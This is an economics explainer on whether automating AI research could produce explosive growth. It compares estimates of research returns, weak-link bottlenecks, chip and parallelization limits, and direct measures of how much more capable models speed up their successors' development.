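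They lead to different expectations for a sudden increase in research effort. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, applies the question to AI. If low gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, a huge supply of artificial researchers is what is needed to overcome it. In Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a permanent tenfold increase in effort would multiply growth by ten at first, but would eventually leave technology only about twice as high as it would otherwise have been, compared with ten times as high if β = 1.

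Firm data point to a smaller initial jump. At the latest response of 0.51, a tenfold increase in research spending would yield about 3.2 times as many patents. Applying that response to the whole economy is speculative, because the estimate leaves out what firms learn from each other and comes from much smaller changes in spending. If markets are the constraint, even those extra patents would raise growth less than one would expect from their number. The firms that owned them could gain sales quickly, but productivity elsewhere would rise only as fast as other firms adopted the technology.

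## Models and measurements of AI-automated research

Diminishing returns eventually offset a one-time tenfold rise in research effort. Machines that do research could keep effort rising, because a growing economy can build more machines but can't increase its population in the same way. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model on this idea, in which AI, like earlier forms of automation, moves tasks from people to machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarizes the model as showing that growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research, but that tasks left to people may hold it back.

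In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a model with several technologies to derive a condition for explosive growth that partial automation can meet.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Growth explodes in their model if

f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A / (1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that machines perform in producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or all other research (A). Each r is the returns to research in the corresponding field. Here α is capital's share of income, not the constant in Jones's equation, and 1 − α is labour's share.

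The terms are summed because all four activities use the same AI workforce, whose size depends on the quality of software, the quality of chips and the money spent on chips. If that workforce does a fifth of hardware research and grows by 1%, hardware research effort rises by 0.2%. With r at 5, chips eventually become 1% better, which adds another 1% to the AI workforce. Software research works the same way.

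Production and general research contribute to the feedback loop by funding investment. A larger AI workforce raises output, and some of the extra output buys more chips. General research raises TFP, and the extra output pays for more machines of every kind, which raise output again. With a labour share of 0.6, this reinvestment multiplies the original gain by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If the four contributions add up to more than the initial 1% increase, growth accelerates.

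The table uses r values of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for other research. The hardware and other research values are 1 divided by Bloom and colleagues' β for chips and for the US economy, respectively.

| Activity | Contribution at full automation | Share needed if people do everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | about 100% |
| Software research | 1 | about 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
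| Other research | 0.53 | not enough alone |

If machines did the same share of tasks everywhere, 13% would be enough. Davidson and colleagues also simulate full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere. The sum is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.03, or about 1.33, and simulated output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years.

The singularity date depends on treating the feedback as continuous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that each feedback cycle takes time because it involves designing, training or building the next system. If the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. If no cycle can be shorter than three months, at most 24 fit into six years, and technology stays finite however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than any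 exponential. The condition is therefore a better guide to whether growth accelerates than to when a singularity would arrive.

### How firm are the values of r?

The estimate of r for hardware comes from a single industry. The narrowest count of chip research would make r about 7 and put the threshold for automation everywhere at 10%. Counting only Intel's research would make r about 2.6 and the threshold 20%. The measure of output matters more than the count of research, because the AI workforce depends on how much computing a dollar buys, not on transistor density. If measuring computing per dollar put r for hardware at 1, the threshold would be 28%. The returns to research also describe an eventual gain, which could take years to arrive because new chip factories are slow to build.

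In the six-year simulation, however, hardware accounts for only 0.25 of the 1.33 and software accounts for 1, so the result depends mostly on the r for software. With the other values unchanged, the sum falls below 1 if that r is less than about 0.67.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early estimate of r by comparing the progress of chess programs with the effort behind them, and found a value of 0.83. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden later made estimates for computer vision, as did Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also studied language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates and adds a new one.

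| Evidence on software | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the newer central estimates are higher than the chess figure, but only one of the ranges excludes 1. Tadepalli focuses on the computing needed to run a model at a fixed quality, because that determines how many automated researchers can run on a given set of chips. Prices of openly available models suggest that the efficiency of running a model more than triples each year. He pools that figure with three lower ones based on training and estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories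 grows about 2.4-fold.

His r therefore counts people as the only research input. The world's AI computing capacity has also been growing, by about 3.3-fold a year according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If laboratories' computing grew at that pace and made up half of their research input, the same progress would imply an r of about 0.9.

A low r for software would not rule out an explosion in the larger model. Even at Tadepalli's lower bound of 0.45, an explosion with software fully automated would require only about 8% automation elsewhere, instead of 5%. Using the Intel-only value for hardware as well would raise this to about 13%.

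### Weak links

All these calculations assume that 1% more AI labour always adds the same percentage to research or output, however much AI labour is already in use. Many economists doubt this because some tasks are weak links, which other tasks cannot easily replace. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

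Jones and Tonetti show how tight the limit can be. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Infinite productivity at cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, but would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

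Those calculations hold the list of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set β at 3, following Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy. In one simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950. Growth then rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

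In another simulation the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These are draft numbers from March. By July the fast case had growth reaching 13% in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

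The slow case depends on a fragile estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call heroic. If automation proceeded at half the rate implied by ChatGPT's answers, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also objects to the model's structure. The model assumes that research improves all tasks through one common stock of ideas, although firms have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them back. It also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than the rest of the economy improves. Coey does not build an alternative model and acknowledges that building one is much harder than suggesting it. Davidson and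 colleagues find that an explosion still occurs in their model despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

Research also has weak links. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a 1% improvement in research machines as speeding up progress by 1% times the machines' share of the research budget. That share shrinks as the machines improve, because spending shifts to the tasks that only people can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, the formula implies that infinitely good machines would make progress four times as fast if they took over tasks that absorb half the budget, and 100 times as fast if those tasks absorb 90% of it. Because automating the last few tasks adds so much speed, it is useful to track how quickly people's share of the work shrinks.

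Tadepalli tries to measure that speed for AI research. He starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He uses the mix of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling lets machines take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software, the only part that would continue with a fixed stock of chips.

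In his model, an explosion driven by software alone requires two conditions. AI must become cheap enough to run in growing numbers, which is the r of 1.07 in the table. It must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, which requires a ratio above 1, and he gets 3.45. Allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this share as a probability. On his figures, the supply of artificial researchers is a more likely obstacle than tasks they cannot do. But he assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, and that 96 test tasks have the same spread of lengths as real research. The first assumption fits badly with work that is short but hard to check, such as choosing a promising question.

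### Scarce chips and crowded laboratories

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If the number of artificial researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher could run a thousandth as many experiments. If researchers and experiments cannot substitute for each other at all, adding researchers soon stops helping, and a fixed stock of chips prevents an explosion whatever the value of r.

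Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of computing and labour to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Their estimates range from not at all to quite easily, and Cunningham and colleagues call them inconclusive. More efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. The extra experiments would help if small ones remain informative, but much less if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

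Some evidence suggests that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better training algorithms cut the computing needed for small models by a factor of 1.5 a year, and for the largest models by 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues raise two possible explanations. The best new algorithms may help only when more computing is available, in which case progress on fixed chips would eventually stall. Or researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. Past data cannot easily separate the two because computing kept growing.

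Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit at any moment to how much research can usefully run in parallel, so even unlimited chips would not make research arbitrarily fast. In Jones's equation, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress, even when λ is below 1. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before they can design the next. The limit rises with better tools, such as simulators that allow many tests at once or software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

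The effect of automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps pace with the number of artificial researchers, it never binds and the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than the technology, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate.

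An r above 1 for software therefore no longer establishes that software alone would produce an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules it out. Nobody has good data on the ceiling, and human research teams may be a poor guide to it. AI agents can start with identical knowledge and share every result, which could cause a sharp, one-time rise in the ceiling. But they also tend to share biases, so a thousand agents may explore fewer directions than a thousand people would.

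### Measuring the loop directly

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid some of these unknowns by asking how much a more capable model speeds up the research that produces its successor. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × rise in research effort per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

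They estimate r at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and computing have all roughly tripled each year. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by the same factor, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

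The recent figure is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI in engineering work. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' figure very likely too high, so 9% is closer to an upper bound than a measurement. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

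Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and an average over the whole period would not show a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time. Neither company's figures can be converted into a percentage gain in research effort.

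The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a true return of 9% would exceed it. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion from his own model, in which the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than any other factor.

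Estimating β requires a record of how much computing and human guidance went into each of a series of comparable advances. AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, which shows that machines can find new ideas, but a list of proofs does not include these inputs.

Crossing the threshold might also change less than the calculations for the whole economy imply. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise output elsewhere. AI might advance quickly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while people still do most of the work in factories, hospitals and chip plants. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, f_S would then approach 1 while the other three shares stayed small, and an r for software below 1 could be enough to prevent an explosion.
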